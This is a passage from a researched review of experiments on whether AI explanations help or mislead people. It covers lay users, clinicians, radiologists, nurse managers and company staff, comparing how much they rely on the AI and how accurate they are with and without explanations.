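Consistent with the popular claim, 28 of the 308 participants commented that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one called such answers "too hard to trust". But most participants agreed with most of Theta's unexplained answers, so accepting an answer did not require an explanation.

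Longer explanations make people more confident in AI answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The models were right on 50 to 63 per cent of these questions. When given the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised the estimates even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. These estimates are a form of stated trust. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment does not show what people would have thought of an answer without one.

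Steyvers and colleagues also found a way to make explanations more useful. The usual explanations sounded equally confident whether the answer was right or wrong. The probability a language model calculates for its answer is often a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right, but users do not normally see it. When the opening words of an explanation matched this probability, so that a doubtful answer began with an expression of doubt, participants' estimates became more accurate and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

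If plausibility makes people follow advice, they should follow it more when the explanation is more persuasive. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Some participants predicted whether a student had passed a course, and others predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o made a prediction first, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

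Participants who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Persuasive wording did not increase this effect, and the extreme version seems to have weakened it, perhaps because participants found that wording unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

That last result is surprising, because following a system that is usually right should make people more accurate, but two things help explain it. First, the gain would be small. If participants accepted five more of every 100 right predictions and five more of every 100 wrong ones, then over 100 predictions, 70 of them right, they would gain 3.5 correct decisions and lose 1.5. The experiment could easily have missed a net gain of two. Second, in an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the additional reliance was on wrong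 predictions, and that participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

### Arguments for the answer and arguments against it

All these explanations argued for the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) also tried giving people arguments for and against it. They showed high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

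There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace, which is what most chatbot users see. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One read arguments for the answer, and the other read arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report what share of the right answers each group accepted, and what share of the answers it accepted were right. The share of wrong answers accepted follows from these two figures. The group that saw only the answer accepted 60.9 per cent of the right answers, and 53.3 per cent of everything it accepted was right. There were as many wrong answers as right ones, so it must have accepted 60.9 × 46.7 ÷ 53.3, or about 53 per cent, of the wrong answers. The table gives the results for all five groups.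 (Another table in the paper gives acceptance rates that differ from these by up to about a point and a half.)

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 75% | 58% | 17 | 43.9% |
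| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that they increase false trust. Their figures do not fit this summary well. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. That group's rate was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They suggest in a footnote that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is probably true, but it also means that the explanations gave the other groups some information.

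The one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points and of right answers by 14. Participants who read them accepted more errors, but errors made up a smaller share of what they accepted. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. A student checking her homework would probably be better off with the one-sided explanation, whereas someone for whom a single wrong answer is dangerous might be better off without it. Only the arguments for and against raised acceptance of right answers while clearly lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

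With 25 people in each group, however, most of these differences could be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the rise from 53 to 58 per cent amounts to about five answers. Two groups of this size can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance. People accepted 58 per cent of wrong answers with one-sided explanations and 47 per cent with two-sided ones, and even that difference falls within this range. The trial does not establish that two-sided explanations work, but they are worth testing in a larger one.

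Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanations helpful in 83 per cent of cases and the reasoning traces in only 56.5 per cent. R1 generated the traces while working towards its answers, whereas a different model wrote the one-sided explanations. A trace may not faithfully describe how R1 reached its answer, but an explanation by another model has even less connection with that process. The ratings therefore measured how plausible participants found the explanations.

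The confusing traces were useful as warnings. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent of their judgments were correct. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a similar case, in which random punctuation marks put users off wrong answers. A company that replaces raw traces with tidy summaries may remove some of these warnings. The group that read summaries was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that read traces, though again the difference could be due to chance.

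### Track records, convenience and price

People can also decide whether to rely on an AI system by looking at how often it has been right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the effects of explanations and of feedback on outcomes in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI system's estimate and could change their own. Some also saw which details mattered most to the system, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

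Showing participants which features mattered to the system did not reliably move them closer to its estimates. Learning the outcomes had a larger and more consistent effect. Written explanations might have worked better than these feature attributions. But the experiments were much larger than that of Palod and colleagues and gave similar results with two different groups of participants, so they are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

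Learning the outcomes did little to improve participants' accuracy, although the AI was better at the task than they were. Some participants adjusted their estimates past the AI's. For example, someone who first estimated 40 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 60 and settled on 70 would have been closer to the AI's estimate if she had trusted it less. Others moved away from the AI's estimate, often after a case in which following it had made them less accurate. Seeing a track record makes people rely on a system more, but does not necessarily help them judge when to rely on it.

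A game about a lemonade stand shows how explanations and track records interact over time. In the experiment that Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) describe in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, 449 participants decided each day how many cups to make. They played with coins worth two US cents each. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number. All participants received advice of the same quality, but five groups saw it with different labels:

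- A human adviser recommended the number.
- An algorithm recommended it.
- An algorithm recommended it "based on data from lemonade stands over several years".
- The algorithm had also used the player's previous sales and market demand.
- The algorithm had used the data from lemonade stands and was 90 per cent certain.

On the first day of advice, 73 per cent of those who read about the 90 per cent certainty followed it, against an average of about 57 per cent for the other labels. The researchers then made the advice perfect for several days. By day seven, 85.5 per cent of all participants were following it, and the group with the 90 per cent label was slightly behind the group with no explanation.

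That day the adviser recommended making ten cups, and nobody bought any. The next day, the share of participants who followed the advice fell by 41 per cent among those given no explanation of the algorithm, by 16 per cent among those who had read what data it used, and by 21 per cent among those who had read how certain its advice was. These differences were only just significant. The explanations seem to have mattered when participants knew nothing yet about the adviser and when its advice had just failed, but not while its advice was always right.

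Two later parts of the game came closer to testing adoption. On day 11, participants could let the adviser decide for them without seeing its recommendation, and the share who used the advice in some way rose to 94 per cent. Saving people this small effort had a larger effect than any of the labels. On the last day, the researchers asked participants how much they would pay to keep receiving the advice. Those who had seen no explanation offered 1.005 coins on average, while those who had seen any of the three explanations of the algorithm offered 1.774, or 76.5 per cent more.

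The payment result is evidence that explanations can make people value a system more, but the difference was about one and a half cents. In the fuller analysis, the explanations did not significantly change how many people still wanted the advice once it was no longer free. The labels also contained almost no useful information, since knowing that a recommendation draws on "data from lemonade stands over several years" does not help anyone judge whether six cups is the right number today. They misdescribed the advice as well, because the researchers had decided in advance when it would be perfect and when it would fail.

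### Whether the reader can check the answer

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also find that explanations affect opinions more than decisions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. A meta-analysis of decisions by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which Marusich and colleagues cite, found that explanations based on features or rules often add no benefit beyond the AI's prediction alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and that explanations made no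 significant difference.

Some explanations may help a great deal even when the average effect is near zero. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can check whether it passes through a wall, which is much easier than finding the path. In contrast, a list of the features that led a model to predict that a defendant will reoffend doesn't let her check the prediction, even if the list is perfectly faithful. Fok and Weld therefore think that faithfulness hardly matters for this purpose.

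Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow checking and there was no such gain. In the remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, there was a gain, but it also appeared when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The results may match the theory so closely partly because Fok and Weld already knew how the experiments had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

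Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had already tested the idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They assumed that people check an answer when the benefit seems worth the effort, and varied the benefit and the effort in maze experiments with 731 participants. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where finding the path without help would have taken a lot of work. Overreliance also depended on how easy the explanation was to read and how much a correct answer paid. These results support the argument, but mazes suit it unusually well because anyone can check a drawn path by looking at it.

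The experiments with chatbot text provide a harder test. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in the Theta experiment contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. A reader can see that the answer is wrong by dividing one number by the other. Participants accepted wrong answers less often with these explanations than with consistent ones or with no explanation, as Fok and Weld would predict. However, the contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made a difference.

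Links to sources also make checking easier, and Kim and colleagues found that they reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78 to 68 per cent. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. Some of those who clicked must have found the error, because links that merely made Theta look respectable would have increased acceptance of its wrong answers. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it. But when an explanation appeared alongside the links, acceptance of wrong answers was 77 per cent. Participants clicked slightly less often, although checking was no harder, and some may have read the explanation instead.

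People check far more when the evidence is already on the screen. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants considered eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false, and participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two pieces of evidence with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty. The control group instead read a sentence that repeated the verdict and the system's certainty.

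| Text shown | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of the verdict | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the system's verdicts, whether right or wrong. All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Access to the evidence may explain this, but there was no group without it for comparison, and participants could postpone a decision by choosing more research. Participants who had an explanation opened less of the evidence and made about as many mistakes as those who read everything. This suggests that an explanation can safely replace some checking as long as the evidence is available.

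Participants in the control group still reported using the "explanation" in 34 per cent of their decisions, although it only repeated the verdict. Warren and colleagues also found that participants with more trust in the system relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

Fok and Weld's argument fits some of the other experiments better than others. People cannot tell from a paragraph about a stranger whether he passed his course, or from a list of features whether a couple will meet again, and explanations did not make them significantly more accurate in those experiments. For the exam problems, Palod and colleagues chose participants who could not check the answers, so by Fok and Weld's reasoning the explanations should have been useless. But all four groups that saw an explanation were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that did not. This may be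 chance. If it is not, people can pick up useful signs, such as a muddled trace or a strong counterargument, without being able to verify the answer.

This argument applies to decisions such as the bank's. When the model gives "insufficient income" as its reason, the loan officer can confirm from the application that the woman's salary is modest. She still cannot check the recommendation, because the form does not show whether the woman would have repaid the loan. The same is true of whether a prisoner will reoffend. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations do least to improve decisions about parole, where the people Nussberger and colleagues surveyed considered them most important.

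## Experiments with health professionals

Members of the public in those experiments often knew too little to judge an answer without help. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that doctors can spot flaws in explanations that impress laypeople. If so, an explanation that leads a patient to follow bad advice might lead a doctor to reject it.

Clinicians tend to trust AI systems more when the systems provide explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists reported more trust in a system that gave reasons in text and marked regions of the image than in a conventional one. They were also more confident in their own diagnoses. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a positive effect on clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and on their decisions in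 23 of 34. Only six studies examined safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

### Lay people and moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people and doctors. In the lay experiment, 623 people without medical training learned the common warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border. They then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model trained for the task also classified each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

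Every participant saw the model's prediction and how confident it was. One group saw nothing more. The other groups also saw either a heatmap of the areas that had contributed to the prediction, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few sentences of explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the other model's diagnosis and told it to explain that diagnosis, whether or not it was right. The text could therefore be plausible, but GPT-4V had no information about how the other model had reached its answer.

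The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to participants' accuracy or took away from it.

| Shown to lay participants | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, participants answered wrongly only if they agreed with it. The changes in accuracy are therefore also changes in reliance. Advice with text increased acceptance of the AI's right answers by 13.4 points and of its wrong answers by 21.1 points. Part of this gap arose because participants already agreed with most of the right answers, which left less room for an increase.

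Text gave the best overall results because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 points average out to a gain of 7.7. If people followed a less accurate system just as readily, those who read its text would do worse than people without AI once the system was right less than about 61 per cent of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point to Zewe in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, saying that wrong advice hurt more than right advice helped and that accuracy rose only because the model was very good.

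The overall advantage of text over the prediction alone was not statistically significant. The additional harm from text when the AI was wrong was significant, though not by a wide margin.

Three dermatologists had rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, text improved participants' accuracy by 11.7 points more than heatmaps did. Poor text thus persuaded people about as readily as the empty reasons in the copying machine study. In one case, the AI model mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and participants had just learned to look for it, so the text gave them a medically plausible reason for the wrong answer.

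*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The main results seem unchanged from the preprint. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers the published article, gives the same gain and loss for text, the same loss for the prediction alone, and the same figures for physicians.

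### Doctors and skin diseases

The 153 primary care physicians in the same study had the harder task of looking at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typing as many as three diagnoses for each, in order of likelihood. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI's diagnosis was right in about 79 per cent of cases.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, the largest gain, while text explanations produced the smallest, 17.7 points. Zewe's report that clinicians did best without an explanation is true of the averages, but only about 38 physicians received each kind of help, and the difference between the two gains was not significant. The data are compatible with text explanations doing anywhere from 21 points worse to 4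 points better than the prediction alone.

Text helped the physicians judge how far to trust their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. This benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas text left lay people more confident in wrong answers in those cases.

Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. They conclude that medical knowledge protects doctors from bad advice, and Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. They may well be right, but the physicians were wrong nearly nine times in ten to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

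The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33 per cent of the time, although copying the AI every time would have made it right about 79 per cent of the time. At least one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60 per cent of cases, which suggests that they often included the AI's diagnosis but didn't rank it first. Such caution loses much of the benefit of the AI's advice, though it also limits the harm when the AI is wrong.

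To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more, and a larger share of them were "deferential", which the researchers defined as answering correctly only when the AI was correct. This definition does not separate deference from ignorance. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who ignored the AI completely but did not know the conditions in those cases would also count as deferential. Deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, and Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But weaker participants were more likely to meet the definition whatever they thought of the AI.

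### When clinicians had more to lose

Two earlier experiments suggest that expertise offers less protection than this. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from a written history and a chest X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time, which left room for bad advice to lower their accuracy noticeably. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and 4.4 points with a heatmap.

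The researchers also built biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heatmap and by 9.1 with one, but the difference was not significant. The heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis. This should have been a warning, but the clinicians did not reliably treat it as one, even though they knew how to read an X-ray.

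In a 2024 experiment by Maxime Kayser and colleagues, 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with help from an AI system that explained its answers in text, heatmaps or both. Text alone led to significant overreliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. Although heatmaps are hard to interpret, this result gives little reason to expect that text a model writes to justify its answer would have exposed the bias more clearly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that research in other medical specialties has found that AI misled experts.

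### Radiologists and three kinds of text

The wording of an explanation may matter more to an expert than whether there is one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing three kinds of text written by GPT-4. The participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses.

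A control group worked without AI. Each of the other groups received one of these kinds of advice:

- A short answer of about 63 words, which GPT-4 wrote when asked simply to diagnose the patient.
- A list of the five likeliest diagnoses, with a sentence or two about each.
- A diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation of about 189 words.

The table shows how much each format improved the radiologists' accuracy and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's (the acceptance rate). Where there are two figures, the acceptance rate depended on whether the explanation itself was medically correct. For the list, acceptance means agreeing with the top diagnosis.

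| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The step-by-step format did best, beating the short answer by 7.2 points, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. This could explain why the step-by-step format did better than the list, whose readers accepted most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. But it does not explain the lead over the short answer, because radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step explanation as with the short answer.

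Much of the lead may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to explain step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 patients right instead of 15. One more right diagnosis in 20 could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five percentage points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. When they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were correct in 94.0 per cent of cases with the step-by-step explanation, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with the short answer, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom the advice made the most difference.

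The short answer was not purely a recommendation either. Spitzer and colleagues describe it as a diagnosis without an explanation, but the sample they print mentions a mass in the patient's eye, her history of blindness and the signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. The comparison is closer to one between brief and detailed reasons, so it cannot show what radiologists would have done without any reasons.

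Radiologists accepted GPT-4's correct diagnoses in 94.0 per cent of cases when the step-by-step explanation contained an error and in 90.8 per cent when it did not. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, one would expect the errors to reduce acceptance. They seem instead to have compared the diagnosis with their own reading of the case. Prior knowledge can protect an expert in this way too, even if the explanation contributes little.

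The step-by-step format helped both general radiologists and specialists, and it helped those with more than 12 years in the field about as much as those with less. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although their results differed between formats. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

These results may not contradict the dermatology study, in which text helped physicians least, because the advantage of the prediction alone in that study and of step-by-step text in the radiology study are both uncertain. If the difference is real, the studies' designs may explain it. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V generated justifications for another model's diagnosis, and the physicians had only a photograph to check them against. The radiologists worked in their own specialty and had a description of the patient, so they could compare the reasons with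 the facts of the case.

Neither experiment tested faithfulness, since the researchers assessed only whether the explanations were medically correct.

### Nurses and a shift plan

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* examined a system that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people are due to work. The participants were 12 current or assistant ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital. Each participant decided whether to accept 12 suggestions, six with explanations and six without, in varying order.

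The explanations were a few words long, for example "reduction of overstaffing". They were faithful, at least in outline. The system searched for changes that reduced a penalty for staffing problems and broken rules, and each explanation named the part that the change reduced most. Like MYCIN, the system could report its reason because its developers had written the procedure that produced the advice.

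Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions out of six without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their average confidence in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.69 without explanations and 5.75 with them. Questionnaires on trust and user experience showed no significant differences either, although participants spoke well of the explanations in interviews.

A sample of 16 is too small to show that explanations have no effect. The participants' answers varied enough that the study could easily have missed an increase of half a suggestion and might have missed an increase of a whole one. Still, these professionals accepted nearly three quarters of the advice without being given a reason. The shift plan was adapted from a real one, but the nurses in it were fictitious, so accepting a bad suggestion did not leave a real ward short of staff.

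Eye tracking showed that explanations did affect where participants looked. With explanations, they spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the shift plan, where they could have checked it. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need for manual checking. Warren and colleagues likewise found that fact-checkers with an explanation opened less of the evidence. Checking less saves effort if the suggestions are good, but a manager cannot learn from an explanation as short as "reduction of overstaffing" that the nurse in question has already asked for different days off.

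### Whether the advice comes first

Clinicians can more easily use their knowledge to reject a wrong AI answer if they form their own view before seeing it. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying when participants saw the AI's advice. Half made a diagnosis, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. The other half saw the advice together with the photograph and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

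Final accuracy was almost the same whether or not participants saw the advice first, for both lay people and physicians. Seeing the advice first increased the share of lay participants who counted as deferential by an average of 8.4 points, but the increase was not significant. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in the group that read text. Columbia DBMI treats this as a weak point in doctors' resistance to bad advice. But each combination of explanation and order included only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point rise represents three or four people.

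Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that suggests the opposite: diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy if they saw its suggestions before forming a hypothesis, and hardly helped afterwards. Both positions make sense if early advice has more influence. That influence is useful when the system is usually right and the doctor might not have thought of the diagnosis, but dangerous when a confident error stops her from looking further. A hospital would need to know how often its system is wrong, and about which patients, before deciding whether doctors should see its advice first.

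Asking for the doctor's opinion first also takes time, as does reading explanations. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were three times as long as its short answers, and reading 189 words takes about 45 seconds at an ordinary speed. In the scheduling study, explanations did not appear to increase the total time people spent. Participants looked at the main parts of the screen for about 162 seconds with or without them, but with explanations they spent more of that time on the advice and less on the shift plan. People who are short of time may therefore check less when they are given an explanation.

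Xu and colleagues suggest telling lay people how uncertain the AI is to put them on guard. The scheduling study tried this with forecasts of staffing needs, using a shaded band around the predicted line to show uncertainty. Participants often could not say on which days the forecast was least certain, even with a short note on how to read the band. The band lowered their average confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 out of seven but did not significantly change how well they did the tasks. A sentence that begins with an expression of doubt, like those Steyvers and colleagues tested, may put users on guard better than a chart.

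### From photographs to patients

The physicians in the dermatology study diagnosed rashes from photographs, without knowing the patient's age or medical history, feeling the skin, or asking how long the rash had been there. In a clinic, this information gives doctors more ways to notice that an AI system's reasons do not fit the patient, but it also gives a language model more material for a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis. The effect of explanations could therefore be larger or smaller in a clinic than in the experiment.

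The mix of cases was artificial too, since half of the moles in the lay experiment were melanomas, whereas most moles that people worry about are harmless. The researchers set how often the AI was right, and participants saw only 12 photographs, which gave them little chance to learn when to distrust it. A doctor who uses the same system for a year will remember the diagnoses it got badly wrong. She is responsible for what happens to the patient, and she can order a biopsy or ask a colleague when she and the AI disagree.

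The main limitation of these experiments is that participants did not decide whether to use the system. The researchers showed them its advice and measured how they used it, which is evidence about reliance but not adoption. Studies in real clinics have added little evidence on whether explanations affect adoption. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI that interprets medical images where patients receive care. Only two showed clinical users any explanation, and none tested whether explanations changed a clinical decision.

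## Trials in working organisations

Hospitals have hardly tested whether explanations change what staff do with AI advice, but a few other organisations have. A fashion company, a public employment service and a competition for social enterprises each let researchers vary how much people could see of an AI system's reasons. Most of these people worked on real cases, and all could ignore the system. The researchers had to give up some control to work in these settings. Nobody knows how many coats a shop will need when the decision is made, and a result from one company may depend on how that company works.

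### Stock for the shops

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two models at a large multinational fashion company, where staff decide how many of each product to send to each store. Both models recommended a quantity and performed about equally well, but staff could follow how one model reached its number and not how the other did.

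When staff felt very uncertain about the decision, they accepted more recommendations from the unreadable model than from the readable one. They also made better decisions with it. Earlier research on readable models had suggested the opposite. Since the two models gave advice of similar quality, the most likely reason for the better decisions is that staff overrode the unreadable model less often.

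To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten who made the stocking decisions, two managers and two developers. They concluded that staff engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". An employee who can see how a model works may overestimate her understanding of a complicated process and reject a sound recommendation because she thinks she has found a fault in it.

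Suppose the readable model recommends sending twelve coats because the shop sold twelve last autumn. The employee remembers that last autumn was warm and sends twenty. Her objection is sensible, but she does not know how many more coats the shop would have sold in a cold autumn, or whether this year's styles are as popular. The unreadable model would have shown her only the number twelve, so she would have had no step in its reasoning to correct.

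Explanations are supposed to help people find a system's faults, and this employee uses one to find a fault that may not matter. Her mistake is easy to make when demand is hard to predict, because a simple model always leaves something out. It is also hard to discover afterwards, because selling all twenty coats would seem to confirm her judgment, and she could blame the weather if eight were left.

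The interviews also suggested why staff might accept advice from a model they could not interpret. DeStefano and colleagues argue that when respected peers help develop and test a model, staff who are unsure what to do may follow its advice because people with the same knowledge and experience have approved it. They call this "social proofing the algorithm". This reason for accepting the advice does not depend on how the model reached its recommendation.

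If respected colleagues were more involved with the unreadable model, their endorsement may also explain some of its advantage. Interviews with ten decision makers can suggest that colleagues had an influence, but they aren't enough to measure how large it was.

The trial compared two models rather than advice with and without a written explanation, and that second comparison could give a different result. With a readable model, employees can see how it works and judge that for themselves, whereas a language model's paragraph is written to support the recommendation. The employee who found fault with last autumn's sales might have accepted twelve coats if she had read in a fluent paragraph that the figure allowed for the weather, whether or not it did.

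### Reasons that contradict a belief

In a field experiment at a public employment service, counsellors assessed how likely each candidate was to remain unemployed for a long time. All of them could see a prediction from a model that combined many small decision trees, and one group also saw SHAP scores for the factors behind it. The counsellors made worse decisions when the score for a factor conflicted with what they already believed about it.

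The researchers think the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the disputed factor and away from the others. A counsellor who believes age hardly matters in her region might see age at the top of the list, spend her time deciding whether the model is right about it, and overlook the candidate's lack of recent experience. This can happen even when the scores are accurate, so a fairly faithful explanation can still lead to a worse decision.

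The professionals in both trials had their own theories about the work. They could compare the explanation with their experience, as Herrewijnen and colleagues would expect, but that experience also gave them reasons to reject good advice. Neither trial used explanations written in sentences.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a trial of whether GPT-4 could help staff at MIT Solve screen applications. MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups with a social purpose. It received more than 2,200 applications in 2024. Its staff normally reject about half before outside judges see the rest, but the growing numbers had become too much for them.

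GPT-4 judged 48 applications, chosen at random from the 531 submitted to a health competition, against MIT Solve's five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regard three of these as objective: whether the product has reached at least the prototype stage, whether it addresses the competition's question, and whether it depends on technology. They regard the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. To pass, an application had to meet all five. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 and failing 28.

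The 228 screeners included 20 members of MIT Solve's staff and 52 of its judges and affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit. Each person screened 10 to 30 applications, some under one condition and some under another. Screeners worked alone in the first condition, saw whether GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail on each criterion in the second, and also saw its written reasons in the third. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

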